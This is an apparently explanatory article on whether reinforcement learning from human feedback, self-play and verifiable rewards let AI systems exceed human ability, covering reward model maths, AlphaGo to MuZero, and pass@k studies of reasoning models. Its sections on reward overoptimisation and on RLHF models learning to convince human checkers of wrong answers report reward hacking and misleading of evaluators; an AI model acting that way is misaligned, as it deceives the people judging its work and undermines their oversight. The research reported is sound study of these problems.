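Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training reduces a loss equal to −ln of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and the next update moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and a larger update moves them closer together. Over many comparisons, the difference settles at 1 if people choose A 73% of the time, and at about 2.2 if they choose it 90% of the time. The difference in scores therefore measures how reliably people prefer one answer to the other, which may not match how much better it is.

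In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers with high scores. The developers subtract the same kind of penalty that Han and colleagues used in their Go experiment, with a strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. If training worked perfectly, the final policy π would be related to the starting policy π₀ by

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × e^(r/β)

In a simplified case, the two answers above are the only ones possible and the starting model writes A 20% of the time. With β = 0.5, training multiplies A's share relative to B's by e², or about 7.4, and the trained model writes A about 65% of the time. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the trained model writes A nearly always.

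The penalty is not a hard limit on what the model can learn. At β = 0.1, an answer that the starting model writes once in a million attempts can become as common as its usual answer if it scores 1.4 points higher. In practice, the reward model can only score answers that the model produces during training, and the model may never produce one that rare.

### Does human judgement set a ceiling?

Silver and Sutton argue that human judgement itself sets the limit. Rating actions before anyone has seen their results, they write, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent can't discover a better strategy that the raters underrate. The formulas above support this. Suppose B is the better answer but looks odd, so 73% of raters choose A. The reward model will learn to score A higher, and the more computing power developers use to train the language model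 on those scores, the less often it will write B.

They also argue from history that an agent trained 5,000 years ago to match the best human reasoning might have explained a physical problem by appeal to spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. In their account, people moved past each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, which an agent that only matched expert opinion could not have done. The argument is convincing for physics, where experts were wrong for centuries and could not have known it just by examining their theories, but less convincing for tasks where good work is easy to spot.

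The standard reply is that people can often recognise work that they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues demonstrated this by training a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. The robot had no hand-written reward or demonstration to learn from. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, it could do one backflip after another and land upright each time. The person could not have worked out how hard to drive each joint at each moment. Their choices contained at most 900 bits of information, less than a short paragraph of text, and the robot learned the rest by trial and error.

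Something similar happens with language. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a model trained with RLHF to the human ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated the human summaries, the figure was 43%. The people who wrote the posts were not professional editors, so this doesn't show that the RLHF model was better than the best people, but it was clearly better than the people it first learned from.

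A reward model can be more accurate than the people who trained it, for the same reason as the chess models. It learns from the choices of many raters, and if their mistakes are independent, it will tend towards the majority view. But it will also learn any prejudices that most raters share.

None of these examples quite refutes Silver and Sutton, because people supplied the idea of what a backflip looks like and what makes a good summary. The robot did something the person couldn't do but could still judge. RLHF therefore moves the limit from the best work people can produce to the best work they can distinguish from something worse. The second limit is sometimes much higher. Epoch AI gives the example of software problems that come with tests, where a solution can be hard to write but easy to check.

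### What happens when training pushes a learned reward too far?

A reward model only approximates the raters' judgement, and a language model trained against it will learn to exploit its errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and tracked both the gold reward and the smaller models' scores.

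The score from the small reward model kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Its path followed a simple formula. Let d be the square root of the drift from the starting model, measured as in the penalty above. When the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the best one, the gain in gold reward is roughly

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants to fit to the data, and this β has nothing to do with the strength of the penalty. The drift here depends only on n and is equal to ln n − (n − 1)/n. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking the best of 76,000 gives a gain of only 1.15, even though the winning answer has a higher score from the small reward model. For reinforcement learning they found a slightly different formula with the same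 general shape.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. In these experiments, the widely used penalty for drifting gave no better gold score for a given amount of drift than stopping the training earlier.

Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and found ways to soften it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examined newer methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Quality still rose and then fell, often before the model had finished one pass through the data. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained several reward models and optimized the language model's answers for the lowest of their scores, or for an average that was lowered when the reward models disagreed.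 With best-of-n selection, this nearly eliminated the decline.

But that result came from one setting, and even there the decline had not completely gone. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* They found that reward models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, and then all of them approve the same bad answer, so a vote among them cancels only the mistakes they don't share.

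### When is the ceiling real?

Gao and colleagues measured how far a learned reward departs from the judge it copies. Developers can narrow that gap by collecting more comparisons, especially new ones that cover what the model has recently learned to do. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

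New comparisons don't help when the judges are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems. They might have caught more errors with more time or better tools, so this ceiling depends partly on how much time and help the judges get.

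The ceiling is lowest where people must judge quickly, before seeing the results, and tend to make the same mistakes. If all the doctors on a panel underrate a new treatment, a model trained on their judgements will learn to underrate it too, however many doctors there are. The ceiling is much higher where people can easily recognise a good result when they see it, as with the backflip. If the reward is grounded, for example in how patients did on the treatment, the doctors' opinion no longer limits what the model can learn, though careless reporting of the results still could. Board games avoid that problem too, because the rules decide who won.

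## How did self-play find better moves than people in board games?

Programs that learn by playing against themselves now play Go and chess far better than any person. Their designers have gradually stopped giving them things that earlier programs needed.

| Program | Games | Expert games | Hand-made features | Rules inside the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (early 1990s) | Backgammon | None | Yes, in the strongest versions | Supplied |
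| AlphaGo (2016) | Go | 30 million positions | Yes | Supplied |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Go | None | None, but it used the board's symmetry | Supplied |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Chess, shogi, Go | None | None | Supplied |
| MuZero (2019) | The same three and 57 Atari games | None | None | Learned |

### TD-Gammon and AlphaGo

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a small neural network that estimated the outcome of a backgammon game from any position. To choose a move, the program rated every position it could reach with its dice roll and picked the best. After each move, training shifted the network's earlier estimate slightly towards the new one. For example, if the estimated chance of winning fell from 60% to 50%, moving the earlier estimate a tenth of the way would lower it to 59%. At the end of the game, training used the actual result instead of a new estimate.

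TD-Gammon's network started with random weights and played so badly that games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games against itself, with only the positions of the pieces as input, it was about as good as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. Tesauro then added inputs for features that experts look at, such as the strength of a blockade. The first version with these features lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. A later version, which also looked further ahead, lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. TD-Gammon nearly equalled the best players without training on expert games, though it still relied on expert ideas about what matters in a position.

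Go was harder because a position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had written a good formula for judging who is ahead. DeepMind returned to human games for its first successful program. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's move 57.0% of the time. Accuracy was 55.7% when the input was only the board and recent moves, without hand-made features. They then had a copy of the network play against earlier versions of itself and learn from the results. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games.

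AlphaGo also needed a network to estimate who was winning, but there were too few human games to train one well. A network trained on those games memorised their results, so its error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues instead used 30 million self-play games, training the network on one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, almost the same as the 0.226 on the training positions.

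In the finished program, these networks guided a search through possible future moves. The search worked better with suggestions from the network that imitated people than with those from the stronger self-play network, presumably because people consider a variety of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on one. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

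### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed both the expert games and the hand-made features. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, has a single neural network that takes in the current positions of the stones and those from the last few moves. It outputs a probability p for every possible move and a value v from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win). At first the weights are random, so both outputs are useless.

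Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each pass starts at the current position and follows the most promising move, then the most promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position once. For each move along the path, the program then updates how often the search has tried it and the average value of the positions it led to.

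The search picks the move with the highest score on this rule:

score = Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total of n over all moves from this position, and c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has hardly explored.

Suppose c = 1 and N = 100. The network assigned P = 0.60 to move A and P = 0.05 to move B. The search has tried A 80 times, with an average value of 0.50, and B once, with a value of 0.45.

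A: 0.50 + 0.60 × 10/81 ≈ 0.57

B: 0.45 + 0.05 × 10/2 = 0.70

So the search tries B next, although the network gave it a low probability and its one result was slightly worse. If B's average stays at 0.45, its score drops below A's after three more tries, so little computation is wasted. If the average rises to 0.60, B's score stays at about 0.70 and the search keeps exploring it. The program can therefore find a good move that the network alone would have missed.

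After 1,600 passes, the program turns the number of times it tried each move into probabilities, written π. If the search tried A 480 times, B 960 times and all other moves 160 times in total, then A gets 0.30, B gets 0.60 and the rest share 0.10. For the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks its move at random with these probabilities, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the move that the search tried most. It also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities for the current position, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search could try any move.

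When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is +1 if the player to move in a given position went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Each position then becomes a training example, and training changes the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term compares the predicted value with the result. For a position the network valued at 0.2, the term is 0.64 if the player won and 1.44 if the player lost. The second term, a sum over the possible moves a, compares the network's move probabilities with those from the search. This example treats all the other moves as one move, to which the network gave the remaining 0.35. The term is then about 2.06, mostly because the network gave only 0.05 to B, the move the search preferred. It would fall to its minimum of 0.90 if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. The last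 term, with k = 0.0001, is a small penalty on large weights that discourages the network from memorising its examples.

Each round of training brings the network's first guess closer to what the search found by looking ahead, so the next search starts from better guesses and can find better moves. Without the game results, the network would only learn to match its own search, whether or not that search was any good. As a further check, a new version of the network was used to generate self-play games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best version.

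Even after training, AlphaGo Zero's network played much worse without search. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it.

### How much did dropping human games help?

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had won 60–0 against top professionals online. These results are indirect but very strong evidence that AlphaGo Zero was better than people.

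But the 100–0 score doesn't measure the harm done by human games alone, because the two programs also differed in other ways. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the move and value networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Master is a better comparison because it used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and kept the hand-made features. Its rating was 4,858, 327 points below AlphaGo Zero's, while the version that beat Lee Sedol was 1,446 points below. Huang and Lin's figure of over 1,300 points for dropping human games therefore seems to include gains from the better network. Even the 327-point gap can't be attributed to human games alone, because AlphaGo Zero also dropped the hand-made features.

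In another test, researchers trained a network of the same design only to imitate human games. It played better at first, but the self-play program overtook it within 24 hours, even though the imitating network remained better at predicting experts' moves.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people already knew about Go. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It found the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations that were new, as far as Go experts could tell. It learned ladders, a simple chasing pattern that people learn in their first lessons, surprisingly late.

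### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaGo Zero still relied on a fact special to Go, that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change what a position means. This gave it eight training examples from every position. Its designers had also tuned its search for Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used neither aid and was trained separately on chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The settings were the same for all three games except for the amount of exploration noise.

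| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that specialists had refined for years. The learning took more computation than the training times suggest, because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games in parallel. A single chip would have needed about five years to generate the chess games.

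AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining far fewer positions, about 80,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training, it found and regularly played each of the 12 most popular human openings, so people had evidently got a lot right. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, and calls it surprising that a single design could handle three such different games.

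AlphaZero's search still used the rules to work out the position after each imagined move, exclude illegal moves, and recognise the end of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced all three uses with a world model in their program MuZero. One part of the network turns the board into a long list of numbers. A second part takes that list and a possible move and produces a new list for the situation after the move. A third estimates move probabilities and a value from any such list. Training follows real games five moves ahead and adjusts all the parts together so that their predictions match the search's choices and the final result. The lists don't have to represent the stones or pieces, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't affect good play.

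MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It also learned 57 Atari video games and outperformed the previous best method in 42 of them.

MuZero planned ahead using a model it had learned, without being given the rules for that planning. A program that knew the rules still ran the actual games, gave MuZero the legal moves in the current position and determined the winner. How well the planning works depends on how accurate the learned model is. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with searches up to a hundred times longer than those it had trained with. In the Atari games, improvement stopped at around 100 search passes per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues think may be because the model was less accurate there.

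### What have people learned from the programs?

Backgammon players changed their openings because of TD-Gammon. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls, such as 2-1, by moving a piece to a point where the opponent might well hit it, hoping to build a strong position there. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the positions after this move and a quieter one thousands of times with different dice. The quieter move did better. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 the old move had almost disappeared, according to Tesauro. This is good evidence of a real discovery, since players tested the move in competition.

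The most famous example in Go is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which astonished professional commentators. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls thinking about the move for years and being delighted to learn that human players had since improved. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) documented that improvement by analysing more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more novel moves, which may explain part of the improvement.

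That analysis used a Go program to judge the quality of moves, so players could score better by memorising openings that Go programs often play, without necessarily understanding them. The earlier *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that seeing a program's moves may not improve people's decisions much, while seeing the reasoning behind them does seem to help. These before-and-after comparisons can't completely rule out other causes of improvement, such as better training for young professionals.

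Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach AlphaZero's knowledge directly to people. They developed a method to extract chess concepts from the network, looked for ones that went beyond existing human knowledge, and chose positions that illustrated them. All four top grandmasters who studied these positions got better at solving similar ones. So at least some of what AlphaZero had found was new even to leading players, and they could learn it. But the sample was very small, and getting better at solving selected positions may not lead to more wins.

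### When does self-play work?

All these programs played games with known rules and had a perfect simulator that needed very little computing time. If AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million games had been played one after another on a real board, at an hour each, they would have taken about 560 years. Tesauro noted a similar limit in finance, where a program learning to trade may have only a fixed amount of past data. MuZero could plan without knowing the rules, but someone still had to supply a very large number of games.

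The games also end with a clear result, even when both players move at random. Language models that set their own problems need another source of clear results, such as the proof checker AlphaProof uses.

The remaining condition is that the game has two players and is zero-sum, meaning one player wins exactly what the other loses. If such a game also has no hidden information, every position has one correct value under perfect play, so it makes sense to look for moves that no opponent can beat. When players need to cooperate, a program that does well with a copy of itself may still do badly with others. For example, two copies of a driving program could learn to drive on the left and never hit each other, but crash immediately in a country where people drive on the right.

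Even in zero-sum games, self-play doesn't always lead to improvement. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that learns only to beat its latest version can go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without getting better. The first AlphaGo played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, partly to avoid tuning its play to a single opponent. Poker adds hidden cards, which Schrittwieser and colleagues say their method does not directly address. Other programs have beaten professionals at poker with different techniques.

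### Weaknesses that self-play missed

A program that learns only from its own games encounters only the positions those games reach. Tesauro warned that in a game without dice, self-play might cover a very narrow range of positions and produce "some horrible strategy" that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen this in checkers and Go. Dice force a backgammon program into unfamiliar positions. AlphaGo Zero's noise and random early moves also produce some unfamiliar positions, but they rarely lead to a long series of moves that both sides rate as bad.

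Researchers later looked for weaknesses in strong Go programs by training a second program only to beat a strong one, whose weights they kept fixed. The second program won most of these games, even though it played so oddly that a human amateur could beat it. Its best-known trick is to let the strong program form a ring of stones and then surround the ring. The strong program treats the ring as safe and responds too late. People have since learned the trick and used it to beat strong programs without a computer's help during the game.

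Developers have tried to defend against these attacks by adding positions from them to the training games, training attacker and defender against each other in repeated rounds, and using a different type of network. The retrained programs cope much better with the attacks they trained against, but new attackers have still found ways to beat them. Longer searches make the attacks harder but don't rule them out. A Go program can therefore be far better than any professional in normal play and still lose a group of stones that an ordinary club player would save.

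## Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities or sharpen old ones?

Many problems in mathematics and programming have results as clear as a board game's, because a short program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on the results of these checks and has greatly raised their scores. Researchers disagree about whether the trained models can solve problems they couldn't solve before, or only solve more reliably the ones they already solved occasionally.

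### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a useful example because its developers skipped the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion weights.

At each training step, the model got 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, giving its reasoning before the final answer. A program gave separate rewards for a correct final answer and the right layout, but nothing judged the reasoning itself. The developers did not use a learned reward model for these questions because they had found that a language model learns to exploit one during long training.

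The learning method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. The result of the comparison is called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Ignoring layout, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87. A right answer therefore counts for more on a hard question, where few answers are right, than on an easy one.

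Training then makes the answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Let ρ be an answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the group's average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

minus a penalty for drifting. The clip function keeps ρ within the two limits. With ε = 0.2, making a right answer more than 20% likelier brings no further gain in that step, so one lucky answer can't change the model too much. The penalty is the same kind that developers use in RLHF, but it was weak (β = 0.001), and every 400 steps the developers replaced the reference model with the current one. It slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point.

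Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both final scores are far above the average human competitor's, but the problems had known solutions, so the model's correct answers were not new to humanity.

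The answers also became much longer. The model began to check its work and try alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. Accuracy and length both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length to about 65,000 tokens, so some of the improvement came from having more room to write.

Guo and colleagues describe these habits as emerging from training, but also conclude that base models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which training unlocks. These claims differ, but a rise in average accuracy is consistent with both.

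### Why one attempt is not enough to tell

Suppose a model gets a question right 2% of the time. If it writes eight answers, the probability that all of them are wrong is 0.98⁸, or about 85%. Every reward then equals the mean of zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from these rewards. The same happens when all eight answers are right. Most of the learning therefore comes from questions the model gets right only some of the time.

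This means that average accuracy can rise while the hardest questions get no better, or even get worse. To see this, researchers use pass@k. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score on a whole test is the average over its problems. Take a test with two problems, A and B:

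| | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 2% | 26% | 51% | 86% |
| After training | 95% | 0% | 47.5% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but the base model does better when each gets four. Training on problem A alone can make the model worse at problem B, because the same weights produce the answers to both. Updates that make the model better at A may remove the unusual approach that occasionally solved B.

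The base model is more useful when its answers can be checked, for example with a proof checker and time for 64 attempts, but the model trained with reinforcement learning is more useful to someone who asks once and has to trust the answer.

In practice nobody knows p, so researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of possible sets of k answers that include at least one correct one. For example, if one of four answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%.

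### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on open models from the Qwen and Llama families, most with 7 to 32 billion weights. It uses six sets of mathematics problems and tests of programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 answers per problem on the hardest ones.

In nearly every case, the trained model was ahead at one attempt, but the base model caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook it. On Minerva, one of the mathematics tests, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a smaller base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. Among about 50 consecutive programming problems, the trained model solved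 20, and its starting model solved 19 of those.

Luck doesn't seem to explain the result, although a model with enough attempts can guess a right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one sound solution. On AIME, five of six did, leaving out one unclear case, though this was a very small check. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the set of tests.

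They also tested two other explanations. The penalty for drifting didn't cause the crossing, which also appeared in runs without a penalty, and adding one lowered pass@128 further. Trained models also give less varied answers than the base model, but raising the temperature until the variety matched narrowed the gap only slightly.

In their most controlled experiment, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on others from the same collection:

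| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss after 150 steps is less than a point, and on an easier test all six learning algorithms tested came out slightly ahead of the base model even at 256 attempts. The clear loss came later. By step 450, with 128 problems in each step, the model had seen each training problem about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its questions only 1.6 times. Between steps 150 and 450, the model's accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the others. That looks a lot like memorisation, which may partly explain why it could solve fewer new problems.

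### Why distillation looks different

Yue and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a model learns to imitate answers written by a stronger one. They compared a small Qwen model, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, with its base model. The distilled model did clearly better at every number of attempts, including the largest. It could solve problems that were out of the base model's practical reach.

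DeepSeek's own experiments support the same conclusion. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), small models that learned from R1's answers did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning.

But this comparison isn't quite fair to reinforcement learning, because the teacher was a far larger model that knew more from the start, and some of what it passed on probably came from its own reinforcement learning. Distillation shows that a small model can learn a new skill from a teacher, but not how the first model to have that skill could learn it, which is what matters for going beyond human knowledge.

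### Can training reinforce an answer that never appears?

There is a formal argument for a ceiling. For a question x, the part of a GRPO update that depends on the reward is proportional to

Σ Aᵢ ∇ ln π(yᵢ | x)

where the gradient ∇ gives the change in the weights that would make answer yᵢ more likely. The sum includes only answers that the model actually wrote. If it never writes a correct answer, every advantage is zero, and so is the sum. The model could train on the question for ever without getting a hint of what a right answer looks like.

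Yue and colleagues add that a language model is unlikely to overcome this by exploring. The number of possible answers is enormous, and nearly all those far from what the base model would write are nonsense. Training penalizes the nonsense, which pushes the model back towards answers the base model was already likely to give.

However, a language model gives every possible token some probability, so the probability of a correct answer is never zero. Yue and colleagues accept that even a program choosing tokens at random would write a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. An answer can therefore be out of reach only for a given number of attempts.

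In practice, a tiny probability of success can be as bad as zero. R1-Zero made about 26 attempts at each question during training. If its chance of solving a question had stayed at one in a thousand on each attempt, it would have had only about a 2.5% chance of ever producing a correct answer.

But the chance doesn't have to stay the same. The argument's weak point is that it treats each question separately, while the model uses the same weights for all of them. This is why training on A could worsen the model's performance on B in the two-problem example, but it could also improve it. A model that gets better at fractions on easy questions may start to solve harder questions that contain fractions, without ever being rewarded for solving those.

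### Can simple skills add up to a new one?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, turned this idea into an experiment. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the probability of solving the whole problem rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The model has only become more reliable at each step, but it now sometimes solves a problem that it almost never solved before.

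In one experiment, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models trained on 12,800 one-operation problems in four invented systems of algebra that they couldn't have seen in their original training text. One system was based on the turns of a Rubik's Cube. The test problems chained two to five operations together. After 100 training steps, the models solved test problems that the base models had failed. A model's success rate on these longer problems correlated with the product of its success rates on the individual operations, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96.

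Whether this counts as a new ability depends on the number of attempts allowed. Wang and colleagues count a problem as beyond a model if its chance of solving it is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate consistent with 128 failures in a row. But a model with a 0.24% chance per attempt has about a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. The base model could probably already solve the five-step problem by the test that Yue and colleagues used on AIME.

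On a ten-step problem, the same success rates per step give the base model about six chances in a million of succeeding and the trained model a chance of nearly 3%. Almost certainly, the base model would fail all of 1,024 attempts and the trained model would succeed at least once. In this sense, training that only sharpens single steps can produce an ability that is new to the model. These figures hold only if mistakes at different steps are independent and the model knows which steps to take.

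*Select and Improve* (2026) tested the second assumption by first teaching models to solve arithmetic puzzles. Some models saw only solutions that worked forwards from the start, some saw only solutions that worked backwards, and a third group saw both. Reinforcement learning then helped the models that knew one method to solve longer problems, of six to nine steps instead of two to five. Their accuracy levelled off at about 60% for those that worked forwards and 50% for those that worked backwards, and they hardly improved on problems that needed the other method. The models that had seen both methods did better because they learned which one to use.

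Reinforcement learning extended a method the models already had and helped them choose between two methods, but it didn't give them the one they lacked. The setting was small and artificial, and a longer run might have turned out differently. Still, the result fits the formal argument. A model that already makes half the right moves gets some rewards to learn from, while a model that needs an entirely different approach may get none.

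Wang and colleagues also found that some of their models lost skills during training, even single-step ones. Training maximises the average reward, so a model can get worse at a few problems while it improves at many.

### Longer training and a little help

If a model learns nothing from hard problems because every attempt fails, developers can try to arrange the training so that some attempts succeed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They let each model try every training problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by when the first correct answer appeared. They then picked ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it had just failed to solve, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to those 20. Next, they trained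 it with ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to be hard but not impossible for it. They repeated this process three times.

On three mathematics tests, the average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas with ordinary RLVR it fell by 0.5 points. The trained models could therefore solve problems that the base models had failed 256 times. But a teacher had supplied solutions, though only about 60, so the result doesn't show that the models could have learned to solve these problems from their own experience alone. It is better evidence that a little outside help can restart learning that would otherwise stop.

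ProRL (2025) makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities if it runs long enough and covers enough kinds of task. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes this kind of training for a model with 1.5 billion weights. Several of its changes address problems described above. The developers skipped questions where every attempt failed or every attempt succeeded, and allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. Like DeepSeek, they also reset the reference model periodically so the penalty didn't hold the model near its starting point.

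The model improved by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. The gain in puzzles was probably so large partly because the starting model had seen fewer of them and had more left to learn. These gains alone don't settle whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, since average scores can rise without the model becoming able to solve any new problem. The starting model had also been distilled from R1, so it already had a stronger model's way of reasoning to build on.

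### What changes in the answers?

Another approach is to look at what training changes inside an answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a Qwen model with 4 billion weights before and after 460 steps of GRPO, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

In one experiment, the base model wrote the answers, but the trained model's choice replaced its own wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. These replacements affected only about 4% of tokens but raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving about 90% of the gain from training. Just making the base model start its answers with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2%.

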